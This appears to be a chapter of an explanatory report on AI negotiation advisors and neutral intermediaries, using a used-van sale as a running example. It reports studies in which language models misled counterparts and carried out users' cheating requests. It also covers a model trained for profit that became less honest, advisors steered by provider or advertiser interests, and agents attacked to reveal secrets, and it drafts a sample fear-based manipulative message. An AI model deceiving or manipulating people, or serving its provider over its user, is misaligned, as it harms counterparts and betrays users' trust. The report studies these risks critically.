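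Giving suppliers better advice, or equal access to advisors, would not remove every advantage a company has over them. Suppose a supplier can make a part for $40,000 and the company could buy one elsewhere for $46,000. If both sides have equally good advice and split the $6,000 difference evenly, the price is $43,000. If the company's system then requests quotes from 50 other firms and one offers $42,000, the supplier can't get more than $42,000, however good its advisor is. The supplier's advisor can look for other customers, but a firm that makes a part to one company's design may have nobody else to sell it to.

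## Manipulation, deception and leaked confidences

A good advisor can get its user a better price by finding comparable listings or suggesting a firmer opening offer. It can also suggest a lie, or a sentence that plays on the other person's fears. The user is at risk too, because the advisor has access to their secrets and the company that runs it may have its own interests.

### Three messages to one buyer

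Suppose the van buyer has offered $10,000 and the seller wants $11,000. He has told her that his old van broke down on Thursday and he has deliveries on Monday. Her advisor could draft any of three replies.

The first message is "I replaced the gearbox in March and have the receipt. Two similar vans with older gearboxes are on sale for $10,800 and $11,200." All of this is true. The buyer can check the receipt and the listings, and the message will persuade him only if he thinks they justify the price.

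The second is "I can't go below $10,800. I'd rather keep it." In fact she would take $8,000.

The third reply is "How many of your customers will still be there on Tuesday if you don't turn up on Monday?" Nothing in it is false. The buyer never said he was afraid of losing customers, but the advisor inferred it from his messages.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives relevant facts and sound reasons and lets the person weigh them, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. It defines deception as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

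By these definitions, the gearbox message is rational persuasion and the line about the customers is manipulation. The buyer learns nothing new about the van or his alternatives from that line, which works by making him too anxious to look at other vans. One useful test is whether a message would still work if he knew why the seller had chosen it. The gearbox message would, but the line about the customers would probably make him angry. If the seller simply wrote that she could hand over the van on Sunday, that would give him a real reason to pay more.

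Hard bargaining is different from both. A seller who asks a high price, refuses to lower it or truthfully says that nobody else can deliver by Monday is using power she really has. The price may heavily favor her, but the buyer can still reason about whether to accept it.

The bluff about her limit is harder to classify. It fits the definition of deception, but many hagglers would say it is acceptable because everyone knows that a "lowest price" is rarely the lowest. That defense depends on the buyer knowing the custom, and a first-time buyer may not. It also doesn't cover lies about outside facts, such as an invented rival buyer who is coming at six, because the buyer has no reason to discount those.

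Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A manipulative message wrongs the buyer even if he ignores it, but it costs him money only if it works. In Rubinstein's bargaining game, the van seller got $10,857 from a buyer whose discount factor was 0.8. If the line about his customers makes him bargain as if his factor were 0.7, he pays $11,243, which is $386 more, even though his actual discount factor is still 0.8.

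### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and the other person rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the best of them could win £1,000. The table gives the change in agreement compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

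| Human persuaders | Points of agreement gained | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for talking with a professional canvasser.

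The AI seems to have an advantage over experts because it can supply more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 claims and did only as well as the coached debaters.

Text messages written by an advisor are closer to this limited version, since a buyer would find 300-word replies odd. The limited AI still shifted opinions about twice as much as ordinary people did. Most people selling a van are not champion debaters, so an advisor could make them far more persuasive than they would be alone. But a buyer with his own money at stake may resist more than a survey participant, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced negotiators.

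The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with their feeling that the other side had lied. An advised seller may not recognize a falsehood either, and may repeat in good faith her advisor's false claim that an engine usually lasts 300,000 miles.

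Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less in a sale, because the buyer only has to believe the seller until paying.

### Whether manipulative tactics work

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and the AI secretly tried to steer them toward one of the two. Some versions of the AI had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while others had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI.

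In conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the model was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8 percent when it was not. The two versions had similar effects on people's views by most measures, although the one told to manipulate was better at strengthening existing views about investments and reversing views about health supplements.

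Appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behavior, while maligning others and sowing doubt correlated with more change in beliefs. The model may have used fear when people were already resisting, but these correlations are still a reason to doubt that the line about the buyer's customers would work. Appealing to a fear that an advisor has inferred from one buyer's messages might work better than appealing to the general fears in a policy debate, but advisors also often misjudge people.

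### Bargaining models that mislead

The models in those experiments were told to persuade, while *Used Car Salesbots?* studies models told simply to bargain. In each round, an AI buyer and an AI seller named prices at the same time and could each add a message. In some trials, only one side knew the other's limit. Another model, GPT-5.2, then rated the informed side's honesty about its own limit on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 1 for statements that were misleading but technically true.

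Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had average scores of 1.0 to 1.3. In one negotiation, a seller whose limit was $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". The uninformed side's trust averaged 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to believe them.

The misleading messages didn't benefit their senders. The uninformed side got 58 to 70 percent of the surplus, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. It often opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit because it didn't know that limit. The informed side conceded too much, as informed agents did in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations.

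This changed when the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it only for its own profit. Training it as a seller raised prices by 35 or 47 percent of the surplus, depending on the training method, and cut its honesty score by as much as 0.72 points. On the van, 47 percent of the surplus would be $1,880. Under one method, the average price was higher than the buyer's limit, so the typical buyer lost money.

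Trained sellers gained mostly through aggressive prices, while trained buyers gained mostly through their messages. Removing the messages eliminated nearly all of the trained buyers' price advantage. A single model trained to play both roles closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by up to 14 percent of the surplus in some conditions.

These agents were delegates, not advisors, and each untrained model bargained only with a copy of itself. A person would be less likely than these agents to pay more than their own limit. But a company could train an advisor in much the same way, by rewarding suggestions that made its users money. The advisor might then often suggest misleading messages, even if the company never intended it to.

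### Letting the machine cheat

The user of an AI advisor has to decide whether to send a misleading message, and conscience may stop some people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people were more likely to have a machine cheat for them the less explicitly they had to ask for it. Participants reported ten die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75 percent were honest when they had to specify which number it should report for each roll, and about 50 percent were honest when they chose example data for it to learn from. When they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose full accuracy.

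Written instructions, which are closer to how people use chatbots, produced less cheating than the dial. About a quarter of people asked for some dishonesty, with no clear difference between instructions for a machine and for a person. But in this task and another about paying tax, human agents carried out only 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing, while four language models carried out about 60 to 95 percent. A general reminder about fairness had little effect on most of the models. Ending the request with a sentence that strictly forbade misreporting worked best. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may refuse more often.

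When people could choose an agent based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest ones. Companies that sell negotiation advisors may therefore lose customers if their advisors are too honest.

Using an advisor falls between reporting the rolls and turning the dial. The van seller may type only "get me the best price you can", but she reads the lie about her limit before she sends it. Reading it could make her reluctant again, or she may feel that the words aren't really hers. Köbis and colleagues didn't test this, and in their tasks the cheater had no counterpart to face or write to.

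### The experiment that is missing

No study appears to have measured targeted manipulation by an advised person in a real negotiation. The games Zhu and colleagues ran in *Choose Your Agent* come closest in design, because people bargained with each other without being told whether the others were using AI. But everyone had access to the same tools, and trading chips with strangers gives an advisor little personal information to exploit.

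A better experiment would give an advisor to only one side of each real sale and, in half of the sales, instruct it to avoid manipulative suggestions. Researchers could then compare the prices, count how many manipulative suggestions the users sent, and later ask the counterparts whether they had felt pressured. This would be difficult for ethical as well as practical reasons. Akbulut and colleagues used imaginary funds and fictitious supplements partly because researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment, and a buyer scared into overpaying would lose real money.

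Until someone finds a way around this, the size of the risk is a matter of judgment. AI is persuasive in text and often suggests misleading claims when it bargains, and people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. But manipulative tactics added little in the Google DeepMind study, and users ignore or rewrite much of the advice they get. The danger is probably greatest for people who deal with a well-trained system repeatedly, since it can learn which pressure works.

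### Confidences drawn out by kindness

The buyer can also lose by telling the seller too much. MIT's AI negotiation competition provides evidence on how friendliness helps in bargaining. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had 278 people write instructions for AI delegates, which then bargained with each other 180,098 times, mostly over a chair, a rental contract or a job. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests).

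Warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude. They got better results overall because they reached agreement more often, but in negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their conversations ran longer, and long conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition entry called Therapist 2.0, an agent instructed to build rapport like a therapist and then use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value". It closed deals, got good terms and left its counterparts satisfied. An agent instructed to be openly ruthless did poorly because other agents walked away. Some entrants also got good prices by attacking the opposing AI system to make it reveal private information.

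All the negotiators were AI systems, including the counterparts that rated their satisfaction, although similar AI ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with people's own. *Personality engineering with AI agents* proposes testing whether warmth draws the same trust and information from people. If it does, a van buyer's advisor could write the seller a sympathetic note about her dead van and ask how his week looks. He may answer that he'll lose a contract if he misses Monday, which would help her more than any argument about the gearbox. Kindness isn't manipulative in itself, but feigning concern to get him to talk is deceptive.

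The user's own advisor may also give secrets away. If the buyer tells it that he could go to $12,000, it might draft "I could stretch a little for the right van." An advisor built on a model like Golann's untrained bots could easily do this. The buyer can delete the sentence, but only if he notices what it reveals. He could ask the advisor what a seller would infer from the draft, or keep his limit to himself and accept less tailored advice.

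### What the provider wants

The company that provides an advisor may gain from a different deal than its user does. Suppose a marketplace supplies the seller's advisor and takes 5 percent of the price when a sale closes. The seller wants at least $8,000 after the fee, and the buyer has offered $10,000. If she holds out for $10,500, there is a 90 percent chance that he will pay it and a 10 percent chance that he will leave. Accepting now gains her $1,500 over her limit. Holding out gains her $1,975 if it works, or about $1,778 on average, so she should hold out. But the marketplace would earn $500 if she accepted and about $473 on average if she held out, so it does better if its advisor gives her the sensible-sounding advice to accept.

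Advertising creates another conflict of interest. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) explains that a sponsored comparison may favor a product that fits the user's needs less well, and that worries about commercial influence may make people trust the answers less. AI companies also decide how capable their ad-supported plans are and how much users must pay to avoid ads, so people who can't afford a subscription could end up with an advisor that is both less capable and more likely to favor advertisers. US senator Edward Markey has questioned seven major AI companies about their advertising safeguards.

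*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People chose sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they appeared in ordinary search results. They were not significantly less willing to keep the book instead of taking $1, so the chatbot may have steered them without leaving them clearly worse off. An advisor can also steer through the questions it asks. A car-buying advisor sponsored by a lender might ask how much the user can pay each month and never mention the total price.

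The same company may also advise both sides, since millions of people use the same few chatbots. If the van buyer and the seller each tell their chatbot their limits, one company holds both figures and could leak one to the other side. It could also do harm without a leak. For example, an advisor trained to end negotiations quickly would tell both people to compromise. They might settle at $10,000 when the seller, who was in no hurry, could have gotten $10,857. She couldn't tell from the advice that the company had a reason to want a quick deal.

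Users have some defenses against steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a request of roughly two dozen words removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models it tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. A buyer could similarly ask for every comparable van with its price and mileage, then compare them himself. This works only for choices he can lay out side by side. It would not help the seller see that her advisor was steering her toward an early settlement.

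### Advisors as protection

An advisor can also protect the person it advises from manipulation. If the buyer pastes in the line about his customers and asks whether it is a reason to pay more, a competent chatbot can point out that it contains no information about the van. It can also look for a rental that would cover Monday's deliveries. It can check the seller's claims far faster than the buyer can, which matters because the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were so bad at spotting false claims. The buyer can ask for this help after the seller's message arrives, when he is most likely to panic.

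The evidence that this works is mostly indirect. MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI meets negotiation* suggests that AI tools may already be more accurate than people at identifying what is happening in negotiation transcripts, and that live feedback can improve results if people use it thoughtfully. But a tool that recognizes a tactic in a transcript may still fail to persuade a worried buyer to ignore it. Tenants in Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's lease experiment felt less rushed with a display of likely agreements, though they were negotiating with an AI landlord.

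An advisor that checks for manipulation will also flag some honest messages. Suppose 10 of every 100 messages from sellers are manipulative, and the advisor flags 90 percent of those along with 10 percent of the honest ones. It flags 9 manipulative messages and 9 honest ones, so half of its warnings are wrong. A used-van buyer who walks away at every warning would lose some good vans and insult some honest sellers. He would do better to ask for proof, since a seller who really replaced the gearbox can send him the receipt.

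## Neutral AI intermediaries that hear both sides

The van buyer has good reason to hide that he needs the van by Friday, because the seller or her advisor could use his deadline to raise the price. But if the seller doesn't know he wants Friday delivery, she won't think to offer it, even though it is worth $600 to him and would cost her only $100. A neutral intermediary is one way to solve this problem. The buyer and seller each tell it things they would not tell each other, and it proposes terms that suit both.

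### Why people miss trades that would help both

People miss such trades partly because of secrecy and partly because they misjudge the other side's interests. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators start out expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Most of what they learn about the other side comes in the first few minutes, and those who learn early earn more. Many never notice when both sides want the same thing.

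In *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, Bazerman (2003) describes a negotiation exercise with eight issues. Both sides wanted the same outcome on two of them, yet 39 percent of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Those who did agree often thought they had beaten the other side.

People also judge an offer by who makes it. In a 1990 study that Bazerman describes, Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to assess a proposal for reducing nuclear arms. When people thought it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, 56 percent said it strongly favored the Soviet Union. When they thought it came from President Reagan, 27 percent said it favored the Soviet Union.

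Someone with no stake in the deal can avoid both problems. *They saw a negotiation* found that neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice compatible interests. Terms from a neutral party also don't look like an opponent's trick.

### Reopening a signed deal

In 1985, the negotiation analyst Howard Raiffa proposed bringing in the third party only after the two sides have negotiated as usual and signed a deal. He called this a post-settlement settlement. The third party talks to each side separately and suggests a replacement deal. If either side rejects it, the signed deal stands.

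*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) explains that private information becomes safer to share once a deal is signed. Before the price is fixed, the seller can use the buyer's deadline against him. After they sign at $10,000, she can't use it to raise that price. If he then mentions the deadline and the intermediary proposes Friday delivery for an extra $350, each of them gains $250.

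Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang that supports this reasoning. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most. When that location was also the cheapest for them, revealing this before the auction could push the price down. Before the auction, 42 percent of bidders recommended the location, but 94 percent of winning suppliers did so afterward, when they could keep the savings.

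### Selling a web domain

Yang and Nyarko tested an AI version of Raiffa's idea in January 2026 with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs by text chat. One person played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other a small business owner who wanted it. Each received $3 plus a bonus of up to $3, depending on how good the final agreement was for them. The instructions stressed that the two were not competing for the bonus.

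The first deal was final for some pairs. In the other pairs, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It had the agreement and the chat, but not the person's confidential instructions unless the person pasted them in. In a separate step, GPT-4.1 combined the two interviews into one proposal. Each person saw the proposal next to the original deal and privately accepted or rejected it.

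Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 percent. In nine pairs only one accepted, and in one pair neither did. People in the AI group were also happier with the result.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | First deal final | With the AI proposal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | +0.74 |
| Agreement is fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | +0.71 |
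| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | +0.64 |
| Other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | +0.35 |
| Agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 | +0.04 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant, and the margin of error for the first runs from 0.38 to 1.11.

The AI proposals gained acceptance by adding terms other than price. Every proposal included such terms, but only 12 of the 75 pairs had included any in their first deal. Seventy proposals set a closing date or payment terms, and 65 said who would handle the transfer or pay its fees. Many of these are routine clauses that a lawyer would add to any sale, so some of the benefit may have come from filling gaps in the contract rather than from finding trades between the two sides' different priorities.

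Other weaknesses make the size of the benefit uncertain. People in the comparison group had no similar conversation after their deal, so some of the extra satisfaction may reflect the attention people got in an interview or the appeal of a "win-win" offer. People in the AI group also knew before they started bargaining that an AI would look for improvements afterward. Yang and Nyarko also did not calculate what each deal was worth to each person. The main evidence that both sides gained is that both accepted the new terms, which is easy to do when the price is the same and the terms look harmless.

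### Why older software did worse

INSPIRE, the negotiation website from 1996, had a post-settlement stage too, in which it suggested packages that were better for both users than the deal they had reached. *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System* (Kersten and Noronha, 1997) describes how this worked for two users, misty and ldias. The fourth offer ldias made was worse for both of them than his third. He had given up something he valued, but the offer was also worse by misty's ratings, so she thought he was hardening his position and quickly accepted. INSPIRE then recommended several better packages, each user made one more offer, and they reached a deal that no other package could improve for both.

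Yang and Nyarko cite a later study of 163 pairs on INSPIRE whose deals could have been better for both sides. Only 52 entered the second stage, where they could revise their deal, and 21 improved it. With Negotiation Assistant, a similar program from 1997, six of 14 pairs whose deals could be improved reopened them, and three improved them. The program was more useful during the talks. *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (1997) reports that 29 of 68 pairs who used it reached a deal with joint gains, compared with 4 of 34 pairs who negotiated face to face or by email.

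Both programs calculated their suggestions from preferences that users had entered earlier, but Negotiation Assistant's users said their preferences had changed during the talks. INSPIRE let people revise their ratings while they bargained but locked the ratings once they reached a deal. Otherwise, one person could change a rating so that the existing deal counted as the best possible, and the process would end without warning for the other person.

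Users also had to resume bargaining with each other over which package to adopt, and some of Negotiation Assistant's users said this revived the unpleasant part of the negotiation. After people had reached a deal, GPT-4.1 asked them what they wanted and wrote a single proposal, which they only had to accept or reject.

The gap between 87 percent and INSPIRE's 13 percent (21 of 163) exaggerates the progress. The INSPIRE figure counts only deals that improved by the users' own scores, and its total includes 111 pairs who never entered the second stage. Among the pairs who did, 40 percent improved their deal.

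### An unequal price stays unequal

The AI proposals kept the original price in 73 of 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. Each person's right to refuse makes this likely, because changing only the price always leaves one of them worse off.

Suppose an advisor has helped the van seller get $11,500, so she gains $3,500 and the buyer gains $500. If the intermediary then proposes Friday delivery for an extra $350, her gain rises to $3,750 and his to $750. Both are better off, but she still gains $3,000 more than he does, and her share of the surplus falls only from 87.5 to 83 percent. A post-settlement intermediary therefore does little to offset the advantage that a better-advised seller has already gained.

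It may even make him feel better about a bad price. People in the web domain experiment rated their agreements as fairer although the price had hardly changed. That could be reasonable, since the other terms had improved. But the experiment did not compare prices with each side's limit, so we can't tell whether people who had overpaid also felt better about their deals.

An intermediary that came in before the deal could change the split. If it knew both limits, it could propose $10,350 with Friday delivery, which would give each side $2,250. But both people would then have a reason to misstate their limits, because the limits would affect the price. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can secure every worthwhile sale in that situation without a subsidy.

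### Mediating a quarrel

Some intermediaries join while the two sides are still arguing. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some disputes had no mediator, some were mediated by an untrained online worker, and some by GPT-5. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology.

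The AI suggested a trade at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. For example, it proposed a partial refund in return for both sides updating their reviews. Sellers' messages also became less angry, fearful or sad after the AI spoke, while the human mediators had no significant effect.

Many disputes ended without a deal, including 47 percent of those with the AI mediator, 54 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with a human one. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. When the two sides' priorities differed most, disputes mediated by the AI produced more joint gains than those mediated by humans, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). A language model played every buyer, so the results may differ when two angry people face each other.

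### Matching sealed bids

A much simpler intermediary compares numbers and needs no language model. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes Cybersettle, a service in which the two sides of a dispute secretly enter figures for three rounds. If the offer is higher than the demand in any round, the case settles halfway between them. In 2011, General Electric's oil and gas division was trying a similar process in Italy for disputes under $65,000. As Sanchez (2011) reports in *Computers step in for lawyers at GE*, the claimant paid a $500 fee, which the two sides split if they settled.

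Suppose that over three rounds the van seller enters $11,000, $10,200 and $9,400, and the buyer enters $9,000, $9,800 and $10,600. The first two rounds fail. In the third, the buyer's figure is higher than the seller's, and the price is the midpoint, $10,000.

Infolaw's *Smart settlement* points out that this method lets each side work out the other's number. A buyer who entered $10,600 and sees a price $600 lower can tell that the seller entered $9,400. Splitting the difference also rewards people for not entering their real limits, as it did in Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-price model.

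SmartsettleONE, the tool that Infolaw describes, instead sets the price to favor whoever makes more effort to settle. Graham Ross told the Law Gazette that it had resolved a court claim for about £2,000 within an hour, after three months in the court process and a failed telephone mediation. Its algorithms also learn each side's bidding tactics and priorities to nudge them toward a deal, so it builds a counterpart model of each person.

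Matching sealed bids can settle a price that two people are too wary to discuss, but unlike a post-settlement proposal, it can't reveal that one of them needs the van by Friday. Pinsent Masons therefore considers bid matching best suited to standard disputes over money, such as insurance claims.

### Drafting a statement for a group

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, from 2024, was the best-known AI intermediary of the early chatbot years, and it dealt with opinions instead of prices. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching mutual understanding through discussion. Members of a small group each write their view on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A vote-counting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement, which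 the members criticize and the system revises.

The 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) preferred an AI's statements to those of human mediators. The margin was modest, with just over 56 percent preferring the AI's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided after deliberating.

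The Habermas Machine uses only the order in which each person ranks statements, which would be useful in bargaining. An earlier version combined estimates of how strongly each person liked a statement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this can reward people for exaggerating. With rankings alone, a van buyer who exaggerated the importance of Friday delivery would gain nothing over one who simply ranked it first.

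Its success is still weak evidence about bargaining, because agreeing to a statement about the voting age costs nobody money. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that optimizing for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason things out together. In a sale, an intermediary that aimed only for agreement could push the weaker side to accept a poor price.

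### Rules for competing agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, want mediators to act even earlier, when people choose which AI system will bargain for them. In their example, two parties use AI delegates to negotiate a contract. Each picks a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but gives the second party a larger share.

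| Outcome | First party's payoff | Second party's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice: cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Mediator bans the tool: cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

When each party chooses freely, both pick cheap models and the second party adds the tool. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, but neither has a reason to switch alone. If a mediator bans the tool, their combined total rises to 8.47, but the first party gets all of the gain and the second ends up slightly worse off.

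Madmon and Tennenholtz recognize this objection and suggest that mediators could allow only changes that leave nobody worse off. Their other mediators use payments, private recommendations or control over information. For example, if the parties' delegates must use the same message format and each party prefers a different one, a mediator can flip a coin and tell both which format to use.

The payoffs are invented and the example involves delegates, but people choosing advisors face a similar problem. A tool that raises one side's payoff by 0.05 and lowers the other's by 0.72 is worth buying for its user but leaves the two worse off overall. A ban on advisors would be harder to defend, though, because it would also deprive people who have never bargained before of cheap help.

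### Whether people tell it the truth

An intermediary's usefulness depends on what people tell it. Fey and Ramsay's *When is shuttle diplomacy worth the commute?* (2010) shows that, in a general model of mediation, the incentive to lie to the intermediary cancels out the advantage of having one. Rational parties could also reach any mediated outcome by talking directly.

Waiting until after a deal weakens the temptation to lie but does not remove it. Suppose the buyer tells the intermediary that Friday delivery is worth $200 to him when it is really worth $600. If the intermediary splits the apparent gain, it sets the extra charge at $150 instead of $350, and he gains $450 instead of $250. If the seller also lies and says that early delivery would cost her $400, the intermediary finds no gain and proposes nothing. They miss the improvement but still have the signed deal.

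Participants in the web domain experiment knew they were not competing for the bonus, which probably made honesty easier than it would be in a real sale. People who expect a second stage could also save their concessions for it, but Yang and Nyarko's results show no sign of this. Pairs who knew an AI would follow were slightly more likely than the others to include non-price terms in their first deal (16 percent compared with 10 percent).

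### Who runs it

The right to refuse protects each person from a worse deal, but it doesn't guarantee a fair share of the gain. Any charge between $100 and $600 for Friday delivery makes both the buyer and the seller better off. If the intermediary proposes $590, the buyer gains $10 and the seller gains $490. The buyer may well accept, because he can't see how much the seller gains. A marketplace that takes a percentage of the price would earn more from the $590 proposal than from an even split at $350. People who trust the intermediary to be neutral could find a bias toward higher prices harder to notice.

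The intermediary can also be unfair by accident. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may misread people who struggle to express their views, or who naturally write in another language or in nonstandard English. The result would favor the more articulate side. They suggest letting people see and correct the model's predictions about them. Yang and Nyarko's participants saw the proposal but could not revise it.

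Yang and Nyarko discuss the objection that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They answer that this matters less for an intermediary that serves two people in a single transaction and makes no money from their information. The intermediary in their experiment fits that description, but a commercial service would need a reason to behave the same way, such as a legal duty of loyalty.

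### What a leak would cost

A leak from the intermediary does the most damage before the two sides agree on a price, because the seller can't use the buyer's limit to raise the price once they have signed. Signing protects people less if they will deal with each other again. A company that learns a supplier badly needs quick payment can use that in next year's talks. The intermediary's proposal can also reveal private information, even if the system leaks nothing else. When it suggests Friday delivery for an extra $350, the seller can infer that the buyer probably values Friday delivery at more than that.

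Designers can limit the confidential information an intermediary could leak. A patent for sealed-bid matching, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, provides for permanently deleting the figures from every failed round. A language model is harder to secure because people can try to talk it into revealing confidential information, as some entrants in MIT's negotiation competition did with opposing agents. Yang and Nyarko's design reduces this risk by keeping the interviews separate from the step that combines them. The buyer chats with a model that has only the signed agreement and the conversation he already took part in, so he can't get the seller's secrets from it.

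## Rules on honesty, disclosure and loyalty

An intermediary protects both people's secrets only if both agree to use one. In most sales they don't, so the van buyer has to rely on ordinary law for protection against lies and pressure. Much of that law is older than AI and applies to the people who make a deal, whoever wrote their messages. TechWyse's *Anthropic's Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers* quotes Anthropic as saying that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Existing law covers advisors better, because a person still sends the message and signs the contract.

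### Which lies the law allows

Under American law, according to *The Law of Bargaining* (Korobkin, Moffitt and Welsh, 2004), a false statement during bargaining can let the other side cancel the deal or claim damages, but only if the statement was material (it mattered to the deal) and the other side had good reason to rely on it. A seller who invents a specific fuel-economy figure for a car can be liable, but one who merely calls the mileage good probably isn't, because courts expect buyers to discount sales talk.

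Courts also expect negotiators not to believe each other's stated limits. An insurance adjuster who said that $900 was all he could pay was not liable for fraud, even if he could have paid more. The van seller may therefore write "I can't go below $10,800" although she would take $8,000. Inventing a rival buyer is riskier, because courts have occasionally held negotiators liable when the lie was specific and hard for the other side to check. One negotiator invented an offer of $10,000 a year from a named man, and another invented a buyer who would pay the asking price for a house and deliver a check that day.

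Negotiators generally don't have to volunteer facts that weaken their position, though some courts require sellers to reveal serious defects that a buyer couldn't easily find, such as an insect infestation in a house. But a half-truth that implies something false counts as a false statement. If the van's new gearbox has started slipping, the seller can't safely write only that she replaced it in March. This matters for advisors because the models in *Used Car Salesbots?* often sent messages that were misleading but technically true. The seller who called $1.95 a "fair price" would probably be safe because that is an opinion.

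Philosophers disagree about whether the law should allow so much bluffing. Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie*, describes a salesman, Zach, who tells a customer that other people are interested and that his boss won't allow a discount, knowing that neither is true. Sherwood argues that such bluffs are lies, however normal they seem. Strudler, in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, defends lying about one's price limit. He argues that negotiators in a suitably fair context accept the risk of being told such lies, without claiming that they consent to them. One-sided assistance makes the fairness condition harder to meet. If the seller's advisor recognizes the buyer's bluffs and the buyer has no such help, they are not taking the same risk.

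An advisor could also make bluffing less necessary. Few negotiators answer truthfully when asked their lowest price, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Is It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?* The rest dodge, change the subject or lie. Some probably lie because they can't think of a good way to dodge, and a chatbot can easily suggest one, such as "I'd rather hear what it's worth to you."

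### When the advisor writes the lie

If the seller knows that a suggested message is false and sends it anyway, the law treats her as if she had written it herself. The case is harder if she believes the falsehood, such as her advisor's claim that this engine usually lasts 300,000 miles. In the United States, a buyer can sometimes cancel a deal over an innocent false statement if it was material, but he would struggle to prove fraud. In English law, misrepresentation requires a false statement by one party, or their agent, that leads the other to make the contract, as Young (2026) explains in *When chatbots mislead*. Young argues that these principles assume human intention, an assumption that autonomous AI puts in question. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, began consulting on who should be liable for harm caused by AI.

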